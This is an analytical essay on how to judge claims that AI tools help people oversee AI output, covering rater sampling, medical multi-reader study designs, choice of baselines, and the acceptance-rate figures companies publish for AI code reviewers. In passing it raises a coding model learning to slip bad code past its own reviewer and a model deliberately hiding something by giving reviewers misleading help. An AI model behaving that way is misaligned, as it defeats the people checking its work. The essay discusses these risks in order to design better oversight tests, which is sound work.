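In the DeepMind study's main round, 72 people giving 36 ratings each would produce 2,592 ratings per condition. With a correlation of 0.1, which is an assumed value, these are worth:

2,592 / (1 + 35 × 0.1) = 576

If accuracy is about 70%, the 95% margin of error is then ±3.7 percentage points instead of ±1.8. Doubling the ratings per person would raise the effective number of ratings only from 576 to 640, while doubling the number of people would raise it to 1,152. The number of raters is therefore more important than the number of ratings, and a company that reports only "10,000 ratings" has left it out.

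Test items vary as well as reviewers. If a test happens to include several bugs that the tool is good at finding, every reviewer will seem to benefit. In their main round, Jain and colleagues allowed for differences between raters but not between sentences. In the later round with the practised pool, they allowed for differences between conversations but not between raters. Leaving out differences between raters probably didn't change the conclusion that the fullest display did harm, because each person would have rated only about four of the hard sentences. The same omission would matter much more if a company asked a few reviewers for hundreds of ratings.

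### How medicine tests readers and cases together

Radiology has faced this problem for decades, because its software also flags possible abnormalities for a person to judge. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates programs that mark suspicious areas on medical images. For some of them, including ones that look for breast cancer, US rules require the maker to show that the program improves the performance of the people reading the images. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives nonbinding recommendations for how to do this. The agency still considers such evidence necessary. In April 2026 it refused to exempt certain radiology AI products from review before sale, partly because their performance varies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

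The FDA's guidance recommends a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several clinicians read a set of cases with and without the software. The study treats both the readers and the cases as samples, because the maker wants to know how the software will work for other clinicians and patients. The FDA therefore asks for confidence intervals that account for variation among readers and among cases, and for uncertainty in the reference answers where that matters.

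For a study in which everyone reviews every item both ways, a simplified formula for the uncertainty in the average benefit is:

variance ≈ *A*/*R* + *B*/*N* + *C*/(*R* × *N*)

Here *R* is the number of reviewers and *N* is the number of items. *A* is how much the tool's benefit varies between reviewers, *B* is how much it varies between items, and *C* is the remaining variation. The table uses invented values of 100, 900 and 2,500 for *A*, *B* and *C*. Each design needs 2,500 reviews with the tool and 2,500 without it.

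| Reviewers | Items | Part due to reviewers | Part due to items | Remainder | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 20 | 1.8 | 1 | 4.8 points |
| 20 | 125 | 5 | 7.2 | 1 | 3.6 points |
| 50 | 50 | 2 | 18 | 1 | 4.6 points |

Results from five reviewers remain very uncertain however many items they judge, and so do results from 50 items, even with many more reviewers. An analyst who treated all the reviews as independent would miss this and report about the same small margin of error for all three designs.

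Much of the guidance applies directly to oversight tools. Readers should be representative of the clinicians who will use the software, and a few people from one clinic may not be. They should practise on cases that aren't in the test, and they should not help decide the reference answers. The maker should fix the scoring rules before the study begins. The guidance also warns that readers may change their behaviour if they learn that the test contains unusually many abnormal cases, so a company should state what its reviewers knew about the share of faulty items.

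The order in which readers judge cases with and without the software can distort the comparison. If a reader judges a case alone and then immediately again with the software, the second judgement benefits from extra time as well as from the software. Readers may also put less effort into the first judgement because they know help is coming. One remedy is to choose some cases at random to be read only without help, and to tell readers which ones only after they have committed to an answer. Another is to hold two sessions at least four weeks apart, so that readers forget what they saw. Half of the cases come with the software's marks in the first session, and the other half in the second.

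People may remember a bug they have fixed for longer than they remember an X-ray, so four weeks may be too short for code. It is safer never to show anyone the same item twice. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) compared how people handled the original and altered versions of web tasks, and gave the two versions of each task to different people so that nobody could apply what they had learned from one to the other.

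The main objection to copying the medical design is the time it would take reviewers. CriticGPT's contractors took about fifty minutes to review a short piece of code. At that rate, the middle design in the table would take 20 people about 4,200 hours in total. But the FDA also accepts designs in which each reader sees only some of the cases. A company could divide its items into blocks and give each block to several reviewers, as long as the analysis accounts for the items each reviewer didn't see.

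### The data that would allow a recheck

To let outsiders repeat the analysis, a company would need to publish a file with one row for each judgement and code numbers instead of names, as OpenAI could have done for CriticGPT. Each row should give the condition, the score, the judgement's position in the session, the time taken and the reviewer's verdict. Excluded judgements would stay in the file, marked with the reason. A second, shorter file would describe each reviewer's experience and training in broad terms.

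Outsiders could use these files to undo an exclusion rule or check whether the tool's benefit faded during a session. They could also resolve contradictions such as another one in the DeepMind paper, which reports the first-round accuracy of majority votes by unaided raters as 80.6% in its main text and 84.7% in its appendix. The later, practised raters reached 85.8%. Depending on which first-round figure is correct, practice improved the majority vote's accuracy by about five percentage points or about one.

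These files also record how well individuals did their jobs. A contractor with a low score might lose work if an employer recognised them, and code numbers alone don't prevent that. If the file shows that one reviewer had 20 years' experience and worked on a particular date, colleagues may know who it was. The company can reduce this risk in several ways:

- Give each reviewer a new random code for every study, and never reuse the identifiers of a recruitment website.
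- Replace dates and clock times with the order of the judgements and the minutes each one took.
- Report experience in wide bands, and merge any band that contains only a few people.
- Leave out written comments, which can reveal a person through their style or what they mention.
- Tell reviewers before they start what the company will publish, and let them decline.

Removing details makes some checks impossible. Without experience bands, for example, nobody can check whether a tool helps only beginners. But in a study as small as Microsoft's, with 12 employees from one company, even wide bands might identify someone. In that case, the company could publish the verdicts without any personal details and give the fuller file to an outside body bound to keep it confidential. Similarly, the FDA's guidance recommends that makers send the agency the data behind their statistical analysis.

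## Baselines and the size of the improvement

Even if a company recruits its reviewers and scorers carefully, it still chooses the baseline it subtracts to calculate the improvement it reports. The usual baseline is the performance of reviewers working without the tool. Other baselines are possible, and comparing against each one measures a different kind of improvement.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
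|---|---|
| Reviewers without the tool | Does the tool help these people? |
| Reviewers with extra time, or a second reviewer | Would spending the same effort on people help as much? |
| Reviewers with the previous tool | Is the new tool worth switching to? |
| The tool alone | Do the people add anything? |
| Simple deference to the tool | Do people judge the tool's answers or just adopt them? |

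One medical trial shows how much the measured improvement can depend on the baseline. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, physicians decided how to manage patients described in written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only conventional resources. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a later review, 92 physicians took part and GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Some of the gain may come from the extra time, and measuring how much would require a group that spent the same extra time without GPT-4. GPT-4 by itself scored about the same as physicians using it, so the trial shows an improvement over conventional resources but not over GPT-4 alone.

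Adding human reviewers can improve accuracy as much as giving one reviewer an AI tool. In the study by Shi and colleagues, single raters working alone answered 60.2% of 1,227 questions about cultural knowledge correctly, and single raters with Gemini's help answered 68.9% correctly. When three unaided raters voted on each question, they reached 71.0%. Three raters cost more than one, so a company making this comparison should publish the costs too.

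Deference matters because it can improve reviewers' results without requiring any judgement from them. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can do better than they would alone by always following an AI that is more accurate than they are. Reviewers can also defer selectively, answering when they know and otherwise following the model, which may explain much of the gain in Anthropic's 2022 experiment.

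A company can often use data it already has to calculate the score of a rule that combines unaided people's answers with a model's. Shi and colleagues tried a rule that took the answer from whichever side agreed more with itself, three unaided people or five runs of a model. With Claude Sonnet as the model, the rule scored 67.9% on the items set aside for testing. People who had seen Sonnet's suggestions scored 63.3%, so it would have been better not to show them the suggestions and to combine the answers afterwards. With Gemini, the rule scored 65.7% and the assisted people scored 66.5%.

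### A success and a failure in the same numbers

Sonnet helped by providing up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. Two of the study's eight datasets show why a reader needs more than one baseline. The first contains questions about bias and fairness, and the second contains questions about whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task. The human figures come from votes by three people.

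| Correct answers | People alone | People with Sonnet's suggestions | Sonnet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness questions (58 items) | 37.9% | 69.0% | 84.5% |
| Robot tasks (511 items) | 84.7% | 82.6% | 78.3% |

On the fairness questions, a company could truthfully advertise a gain of 31 points, even though removing the people would add about 15 more. On the robot tasks, assisted people scored about four points higher than Sonnet but slightly lower than people without help, though the second gap is small enough to be chance. A company that could choose its baseline after seeing the results could report a success on both datasets.

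### What an average hides

Overall accuracy mixes two quite different situations. Let *a* be the share of items that the AI gets right, *q*₁ the reviewers' accuracy on those items, and *q*₀ their accuracy on the items that the AI gets wrong. Then:

accuracy = *a* × *q*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *q*₀

A reviewer can raise *q*₁ just by agreeing with the AI more often. Only *q*₀ measures how well the reviewer catches the AI's mistakes by getting the right answer where the AI was wrong.

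Sonnet alone answered 65.3% of the study's items correctly, and Gemini, which helped by splitting up the questions, answered 63.4% correctly. The values of *q*₁ below follow from the paper's other figures.

| | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, compared with Sonnet | 76.3% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| People with Sonnet's suggestions | 83.6% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| People alone, compared with Gemini | 77.6% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
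| People with Gemini's split questions | 89.1% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

The formula reproduces both assisted results:

0.653 × 83.6 + 0.347 × 20.6 ≈ 61.7

0.634 × 89.1 + 0.366 × 21.8 ≈ 64.5

With Sonnet's suggestions, people scored 7.3 points higher on the items Sonnet got right and 16.1 points lower on the items it got wrong. These changes almost cancelled out, so a reader who saw only the overall figures would conclude that the suggestions made hardly any difference, even though people had become much worse at correcting Sonnet.

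Gemini's result is more awkward, because assisted people beat both unaided people and Gemini alone, which meets the definition of complementarity. To see where the advantage came from, it helps to count per 1,000 items. Unaided people were right on 132 items that Gemini got wrong, and wrong on 142 that it got right. With assistance those numbers fell to 80 and 69. The group pulled ahead because people departed from Gemini's correct answers less often, while they corrected 52 fewer of its errors. (It was also still behind Sonnet alone, so "the tool alone" leaves a company some choice as well.)

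A more accurate AI would make such a loss harder to see, since fewer items would be left on which it could show up. Suppose *q*₁ and *q*₀ changed exactly as they did with Sonnet's suggestions, but with better models:

| AI's accuracy | Effect of the rise in *q*₁ | Effect of the fall in *q*₀ | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.3% | +4.8 | −5.6 | −0.8 points |
| 80% | +5.8 | −3.2 | +2.6 points |
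| 90% | +6.6 | −1.6 | +5.0 points |
| 98% | +7.2 | −0.3 | +6.8 points |

The overall change turns positive once the AI is right about 69% of the time. At 98%, the company would announce a gain of almost seven points, even though its reviewers had lost the same large part of their ability to correct the model. In reality, *q*₁ and *q*₀ would probably change by different amounts with a different model, but the formula would weight those changes in the same way.

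The loss would also be harder to measure, because an AI that is 98% accurate would make only 20 errors on a test of 1,000 items. The company would have to collect extra items that the AI gets wrong and report the results on them separately.

### How far to trust the October comparisons

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Both methods raised accuracy on the fairness questions by more than 30 points. Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on FACTS, a set of factual questions that call for a web search, and by 6.2 points on Liar's Bench, which asks whether an AI's message is deceptive.

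The FACTS result is probably due to a difference in web access rather than to how people use the tool. The version of Sonnet that wrote the suggestions couldn't search the web, but the version that Shi and colleagues scored as "the tool alone" could. Raters may have looked up answers when they had no suggestion and settled for a poor suggestion when they had one, though nobody recorded whether they searched. A tool-alone baseline should use the same tool that reviewers use, with the same access.

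On Liar's Bench, Sonnet's suggestions seem to have led people into mistakes they would not have made unaided. In one conversation, an AI assistant gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. The reference answer is that this was deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's suggestions included both the right reading and the wrong one, and two of the three people who saw them chose the wrong one. Across the dataset, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

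Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational because they collected the unaided and assisted ratings in separate Prolific studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people to the studies at random. Better raters may therefore have ended up in one condition.

They also describe two errors that they found and corrected in their unaided baseline. On FACTS, the unaided condition mistakenly included older data, so about seven people voted on each question instead of three. Larger groups vote more accurately, and this reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On the cultural questions, the scoring program dropped answers in an unexpected format, such as "1. TRUE" instead of "1: TRUE", without warning. It discarded 25.8% of unaided ratings but only 0.08% of ratings from people using Gemini's interface, which constrained what they could type. This accounted for most of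 the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on this dataset.

Neither fault was related to how well people judged, but either could have produced a headline result. To expose both, a company should publish the number of ratings per item in each condition and the number of ratings it discarded. Shi and colleagues withheld the actual ratings to keep raters anonymous, so outsiders have to rely on the team's checks.

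### The wider record

In research on people working with AI, the size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

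People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI's advice. This explanation is plausible, but their analysis didn't test it.

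Most of those experiments predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to gather newer studies, all with generative models, and found much the same pattern. Across 420 papers, people assisted by AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The first figure may be somewhat inflated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, as would happen if small studies with disappointing results tended to stay unpublished. For readers of company claims, the most important finding is that only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a result for the AI alone, so in more than nine out of ten, a reader couldn't check whether the people had added anything.

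"The better of the two" is a slightly unfair baseline because it favors whichever source was luckier in the test. If two equally accurate sources each have a standard error of 2 points, the higher scorer will look about 1.1 points better than it is, on average. Choosing the baseline before the test avoids this bias.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) examined the items on which the AI, GPT-5-mini, was least confident, since help from people should matter most there. Raters saw the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations. With this help, their accuracy on 122 test items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the model alone scored 37.7%.

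The paper describes this as surpassing the AI, but the difference is less than one item out of 122. The gain over unaided people is more substantial, and the formula shows where it came from. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong:

0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3 ≈ 9.9

About two-thirds of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. The rise of 5.3 points wasn't statistically significant, but *q*₀ did not appear to fall, unlike in the October study. Over the whole test set, the best rule for choosing between people and the model reached 69.3%, against 68.9% for the model alone, a difference of about four correct answers out of 952.

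### A success, and how to state its size

The clearest success is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, published in July 2026. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant hasn't responded. The researchers built an assistant that reads the filings in debt collection cases, about 55 pages each, and recommends whether each of seven legal requirements is met. It supports each recommendation with quotations linked to the original pages. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without it, after 80 minutes of training, and gave them up to ten minutes per case.

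Each condition produced 204 case reviews, or 1,428 decisions. The paper reports results for each requirement, and adding them up gives roughly these totals:

| | Students alone | Students with the assistant | Assistant alone | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 88.4% | 93.7% | 92.7% | 93.8% |
| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 | 75 | not reported | 0 |
| False alarms | 144 | 76 | not reported | 0 |

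The last column, which isn't in the paper, shows what a reviewer would score by marking every requirement as satisfied without opening a file. This matches the assisted students' score because only about 6% of the requirements had defects. The study is still a success, since assisted students found more defects and raised about half as many false alarms. Average accuracy doesn't show that improvement, so a company reporting it should always include the score of a reviewer who approved everything.

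Students with the assistant scored about one point higher than the assistant alone, and the researchers say they haven't shown this difference to be statistically significant. It appears on six of the seven requirements. The evidence for an improvement over unaided students is much stronger.

A company could correctly describe that improvement in several ways that sound very different. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, a relative increase of 6.0%, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. Errors fell from 11.6% of decisions to 6.3%, a reduction of about 46%. On the requirement where the assistant helped most, errors fell by 62%. A reader can convert between the overall figures only if the company gives both accuracies, so a claim such as "46% fewer errors" needs to appear with them.

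Assisted students also took 25.9% less time per requirement, which would let the same staff review about 35% more cases. For a court that spends an average of four minutes on each case, the time saved could matter more than the gain in accuracy.

### Why assistance worked there

With the default-judgment assistant, reviewers could check a quoted detail against the page it came from, which is faster than, for example, searching 55 pages for the date of a last payment. Three of the requirements with the largest accuracy gains called for this kind of search. Sonnet's suggestions in the October study came with arguments instead of documents, so a rater who doubted one still had to work out the answer. The DeepMind study is consistent with this, as its raters did best with search results and quotations but no verdict.

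Evidence doesn't eliminate over-reliance. When the assistant was wrong, the law students who had it did somewhat worse than those who didn't, but they still caught most of its mistakes. Raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions correctly answered only about a fifth of the questions Sonnet got wrong.

An assistant can also direct attention to the wrong question. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split items into smaller questions, leaving some for people to answer. This helped with factual questions and long texts but not with detecting deception. For a conversation about gardening, the model's questions covered the gardening advice but not whether the AI giving it was behaving suspiciously.

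Feedback may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Explanations from the AI were associated with better combined performance when participants learned whether their answers were right, and with worse performance when they didn't. The paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly, since studies that give feedback may differ in other ways.

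The same caution applies to any comparison between the October and July studies. The law students had more training than the Prolific raters, a narrower task and a much more accurate assistant. Any of these could explain some of the difference. The July result shows that the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis has exceptions, because the assistant was more accurate than the students and working together did not reduce accuracy.

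Another option is to let people and models answer separately and combine the results. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different errors. It is difficult to decide which answer to accept when they disagree. In the October study, a perfect judge choosing between unaided people and Sonnet would have reached 78.0%, far above any rule the researchers tried.

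### Must people beat the tool alone?

When a company keeps reviewers to raise accuracy, there is a strong case for counting a tool as a success only if people using it do better than the tool alone. Otherwise, as Vaccaro and colleagues argued in 2024, one would use whichever of the two is better. If the tool alone scores higher, the company is paying reviewers who make its results less accurate.

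A tool-alone result covers only the part of the job that the test includes. In the 2024 trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Taken literally, the argument would recommend removing the physicians. But the trial can't settle who should treat real patients, because somebody had already examined the patients and written down the relevant facts, which is a large part of a physician's work.

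People may also have a role that doesn't depend on their average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues accept comparison with unaided people as the right test where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. The FDA requires this comparison for radiology software, though it has separate guidance on measuring how the software performs alone. Xu and colleagues add reasons for keeping people involved that are specific to AI oversight. An AI overseer may share blind spots with the system it monitors, or be fooled by inputs designed to deceive it. Some questions are also about what people want from an AI, and it makes little sense to let the AI overrule them on those.

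Distrust of the model is a good reason to keep human reviewers, but the company still has to show that they catch the model's errors. Overall accuracy doesn't show this. Suppose a tool is right 98% of the time, and unaided reviewers are right 90% of the time, including on 40% of the tool's errors. Given the tool, the reviewers start approving whatever it says. Their accuracy rises to 98%, which is eight points better than they did unaided and equal to the tool alone, but they no longer catch any of its errors.

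A company that gives this reason should therefore publish *q*₀ with and without the tool for the kinds of error it fears most. In the October study, people shown detailed but unsafe plans for a household robot judged 89.7% of them correctly without help, 84.9% with Gemini's help and 81.2% with Sonnet's. On safe plans, help from either model improved accuracy. If the reviewers' job is to stop unsafe plans, the drop in accuracy on unsafe plans should count for more than the gain on safe ones.

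A fall in *q*₀ can still be worth accepting if the tool lets people check much more work. At the rates measured with Sonnet's suggestions, reviewers would have to check about 1.8 times as many items to correct as many of the model's errors as they did unaided. A company could make that case by publishing reviewing times alongside *q*₀. But the calculation applies only to errors like those in the test. A model that was deliberately hiding something might also give reviewers misleading help, and the company would need to test for that separately.

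## Figures from a company's own daily use

A company needs a test with known answers to find out whether reviewers catch a tool's mistakes. But many of the figures companies publish about code-review tools come from daily use, where nobody has a full list of the errors.

Daily use does have strengths that experiments lack. The errors are real and can do damage if people miss them. The volume is also large. Trębacz and colleagues report that by October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Daily use also turns up errors that nobody would think to plant in an experiment. Anthropic describes a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken the authentication of a live service. Its Code Review tool flagged the line, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the problem alone.

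These figures usually lack a comparison. The company turns the tool on and counts what happens, with no similar group working without it.

### What each figure counts

OpenAI published its figures in December 2025 and Anthropic in March 2026. Two competitors have also published figures. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* covers the code reviewer built into GitHub, a site that hosts many of the world's software projects. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* gives figures for Bugbot, a code reviewer from the coding company Cursor.

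| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Undefined | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 52.7% | Comments that authors addressed with a code change | Comments the tool left | Whether the change fixed the problem | Reviewers act on findings |
| OpenAI: over 80% | Positive reactions | All reactions | How many comments got a reaction | The tool finds errors (weakly) |
| OpenAI: "fewer cases" of later fixes | Merged changes that needed a bug fix | Not stated | The numbers, the period and the comparison | The system becomes safer |
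| Anthropic: 16% to 54% | Pull requests with substantive comments | Anthropic's pull requests | "Substantive", and who wrote the comments | The tool finds errors, if the comments are right |
| Anthropic: under 1% | Findings that engineers marked incorrect | Findings | How many findings anybody marked | The tool finds errors |
| GitHub: 71% | Reviews with "actionable feedback" | Copilot's reviews | "Actionable" | The tool finds errors (weakly) |
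| Cursor: 78.13% | Findings that developers had addressed by the merge, according to an AI judge | Findings on 50,310 public pull requests | The number of findings and the judge's accuracy | Reviewers act on findings |

None of these figures compares reviewers who have the tool with reviewers who don't, or with the tool working alone, so they don't test either claim about human judgement.

Some of these figures are also less informative than they seem. Copilot posts nothing in the 29% of reviews without actionable feedback, so "actionable" may only mean that it posted a comment. GitHub also says that a stronger model improved the rate of positive feedback by 6%, but doesn't give the earlier rate. If that rate was 50%, the new one could be 53% or 56%, depending on whether the 6% is relative or in percentage points.

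OpenAI's overall rate of 52.7% breaks down into 46% for comments on code that its Codex model wrote and 53% for comments on code that people wrote. The overall rate is almost the same as the rate for human code, so either few of the comments were on code that Codex wrote by itself, or the percentages cover different sets of changes. A reader can't tell which without the counts.

Trębacz and colleagues use that split as a rough check on whether Codex is learning to get bad code past its own reviewer, and conclude that the reviewer remains "similarly effective" on both kinds of code. They admit that they have no clean direct measurement. The rate they use leaves out any bug the reviewer misses, because a missed bug produces no comment. Suppose human code and Codex's code each contain 100 bugs. If the reviewer points out 60 in the human code and 30 in Codex's, and authors fix half of those in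 each, the rate is 50% for both, even though the reviewer missed 40 bugs in the human code and 70 in Codex's.

### When an author changes the code

Acceptance rates depend heavily on what counts as acceptance. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments from three AI reviewers on public Python projects and counted a comment as resolved when somebody closed its discussion thread. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) studied the popular tool CodeRabbit and counted a review as accepted if it led to a code change or a new entry in the project's issue list. Zhong and colleagues counted only code suggestions that developers adopted.

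| Study | Tools | Definition of success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Several | Developer adopts the suggested code | 16.6% |
| *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* | CodeRabbit | Code change or new issue | 36.4% |
| Zhao | CodeRabbit | AI judge finds the comment addressed | 49.0% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Copilot, Cursor, Codex | Somebody closes the thread | about 71% |

The projects and dates differ too, so the definition can't explain the whole spread. But CodeRabbit appears twice, with rates 12.6 points apart.

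Developers can close a review thread, or even edit the line it refers to, without fixing the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less. A reviewer complains that it accepts −3. The developer reformats the file, which changes the line but not what the function does. The developer next blocks negative numbers but still lets zero through, then fixes the function properly. Later, somebody edits a helper function and lets zero back in. In artificial histories like this one, a rule that treated a changed line as a resolved comment was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem remained. Alenezi built the histories to include such cases, so the percentage doesn't show how often this happens in real projects.

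Developers also turn down comments that aren't wrong, so ignored comments can't all be counted as errors. With CodeRabbit, a common reason for rejecting a suggestion was that it clashed with the project's coding practices. Zhao writes that 52% of the bugs Bugbot reported in July 2025 had been resolved by the merge, "indicating the rest were false positives", but that conclusion doesn't follow.

A company that steers by the acceptance rate can also raise it without finding more serious errors. Cynthia and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a comment would be resolved was whether it came with a ready-made code suggestion. Cursor tests each adjustment to Bugbot and ships it if the resolution rate improves. That's a sensible way to build a product people like. It also rewards easy fixes over difficult warnings, and after months of it, a rise from 52% to 78% is hard to read as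 a rise in accuracy. (Cursor's table puts OpenAI's Codex at 45.07%, but Cursor sells a rival product and chose the measure.)

Two rates with the same numerator can also differ because their denominators do. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani et al., 2025) describes a tool at Meta that reads a human reviewer's comment and drafts the fix. The paper defines one rate as fixes applied divided by all comments that called for a fix, and another as fixes applied divided by fixes shown. Most drafts reach the code's author only after passing automatic checks, so stricter checks could raise the second rate while lowering the first. The headline figure, 19.7%, is the first rate, which has the larger denominator. The paper gives formulas for both rates, which few companies publish.

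### Findings that nobody marked

Suppose a tool posts 1,000 findings. Engineers mark 91 as correct and 9 as incorrect, and leave the other 900 unmarked. The company can truthfully say that engineers marked 0.9% of findings as incorrect, that 9% of the marks were negative, or that 91% were positive.

None of these is the tool's error rate. If every unmarked finding was right, the rate is 0.9%. If every one was wrong, it is 90.9%. The truth is somewhere in between, and it needn't be near 9%, because people who bother to mark a finding may be unusually pleased or unusually annoyed. The company could settle the matter by having independent engineers check a random 200 of the unmarked findings. If they judged 30 of those wrong, the estimate for the whole set would be:

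(9 + 0.15 × 900) / 1,000 = 14.4%

In Cynthia and colleagues' data, only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments (6.7%) had received any reply. The other 93% might have been wrong, trivial or unread.

Anthropic doesn't explain how its engineers marked findings for the figure of under 1%. In the public version of the product, according to Anthropic's documentation, each comment has a thumbs-up button for useful findings and a thumbs-down button for ones that are "wrong or noisy". Pressing either is optional. If Anthropic's engineers used the same buttons, the figure would combine wrong findings with noisy ones and leave out the views of anyone who didn't click.

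### More comments, but from whom?

Anthropic also reported that the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, which sounds like an improvement in reviewing. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reported that the comments behind the original 16% came from human reviewers. That is a natural reading, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify who wrote them.

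On that reading, we can't tell from the rise whether people review better. Suppose people commented on 16 of every 100 pull requests before the tool arrived. Afterwards they comment on 10, and the tool comments on 44 others. The share with comments has risen from 16% to 54%, even though people comment on fewer pull requests than before.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses internal records that a software company gave to outside researchers. The records cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Midway through that period, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved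 without any comment stayed at about half.

Reviewers may write fewer comments because the tool has already raised the same problems, so a drop doesn't prove that their judgement got worse. But reporting only the total would hide the drop, so a company should count comments from people and comments from tools separately.

### Everything else that changed that year

Anthropic's code output per engineer rose by 200%, or tripled, in the year before its announcement. If that meant three times as many pull requests of the same size, then for every 100 the company used to handle, it now handles 300. The number without a substantive comment would have risen from 84 to 138 (46% of 300), even though the share with comments more than tripled.

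Output might instead have grown because pull requests got bigger, which would affect the comparison differently. Anthropic's tool reports findings on 84% of pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines and 31% of those with under 50. If a company had only pull requests of these two sizes, and the large ones rose from 20% to 50% of the total, the share with findings would rise from 42% to 58% even if the tool had not improved.

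Such shifts are large. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 in about a year, and the share the company labelled AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that lines of code per change rose 105.9% in a year and changes per developer rose 51%.

The same problem affects OpenAI's remark that fewer merged changes need later bug fixes. This is the most interesting of the deployment claims because it concerns the code that users end up with, but OpenAI gives no number. Its coding models improved over the same period, which would reduce later fixes even without a reviewer. Bugs in recent changes have also had less time to be found.

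"Fewer" is ambiguous too, because it can mean a smaller number or a smaller share. He and colleagues estimated that changes undoing earlier work rose 1.4-fold per developer, while pull requests of all kinds rose 1.8-fold, so these reversals became more numerous but made up a smaller share of the total. They take the flat or falling rates as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but caution that many defects don't lead to a reversal.

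### Designs that would isolate the tool's effect

The most direct solution is to assign the tool at random, as Meta has done in live code review. Maddila and colleagues describe two trials. In the first, which ran for five weeks in late 2024, a control group worked without the AI-drafted fixes. In the other group, changes spent 5.5% longer in review and reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at them, because they were checking the AI's drafts as well as the original code. Meta withdrew the feature, redesigned it so that only the code's authors saw the drafts by default, and found no significant slowdown in a second trial.

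The second result doesn't rule out a slowdown about as large as the first one. The 95% intervals, calculated from the paper's p-values, reach roughly +5% for time in review and +7% for viewing time. Both trials measured time, not accuracy. Still, without a control group Meta might never have noticed that a helpful-looking feature was slowing its reviewers down, because acceptance rates wouldn't have revealed it. Yang and colleagues mention a study of 4,335 pull requests at another company, where developers acted on many automated comments and pull requests took longer to close.

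To test an oversight tool in daily use, a company could run it on every pull request but show its comments on only a random half of the pull requests. Comparing the hidden comments with reviewers' own would show which of the tool's findings people make without it. To measure accuracy, the company would count the bugs that surface after merging in each half, and have experts examine a random sample of merged changes without knowing whether the tool's comments had been shown.

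Later bugs are rare, so the groups have to be large. Suppose 2% of merged changes later need a fix, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.6% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of pull requests in each group is then about:

7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.016 × 0.984) / 0.004² ≈ 17,300

Deployment data is most useful here, because a large company could reach that quickly, while no experiment with a few dozen volunteers could come near it.

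A company may object that hiding the tool's comments would let through bugs the tool had already found. It could instead hide the comments only until the reviewer records a verdict, then show them before the merge. This still measures what reviewers miss on their own and protects users from those bugs, but the company can no longer compare the bugs that turn up later.

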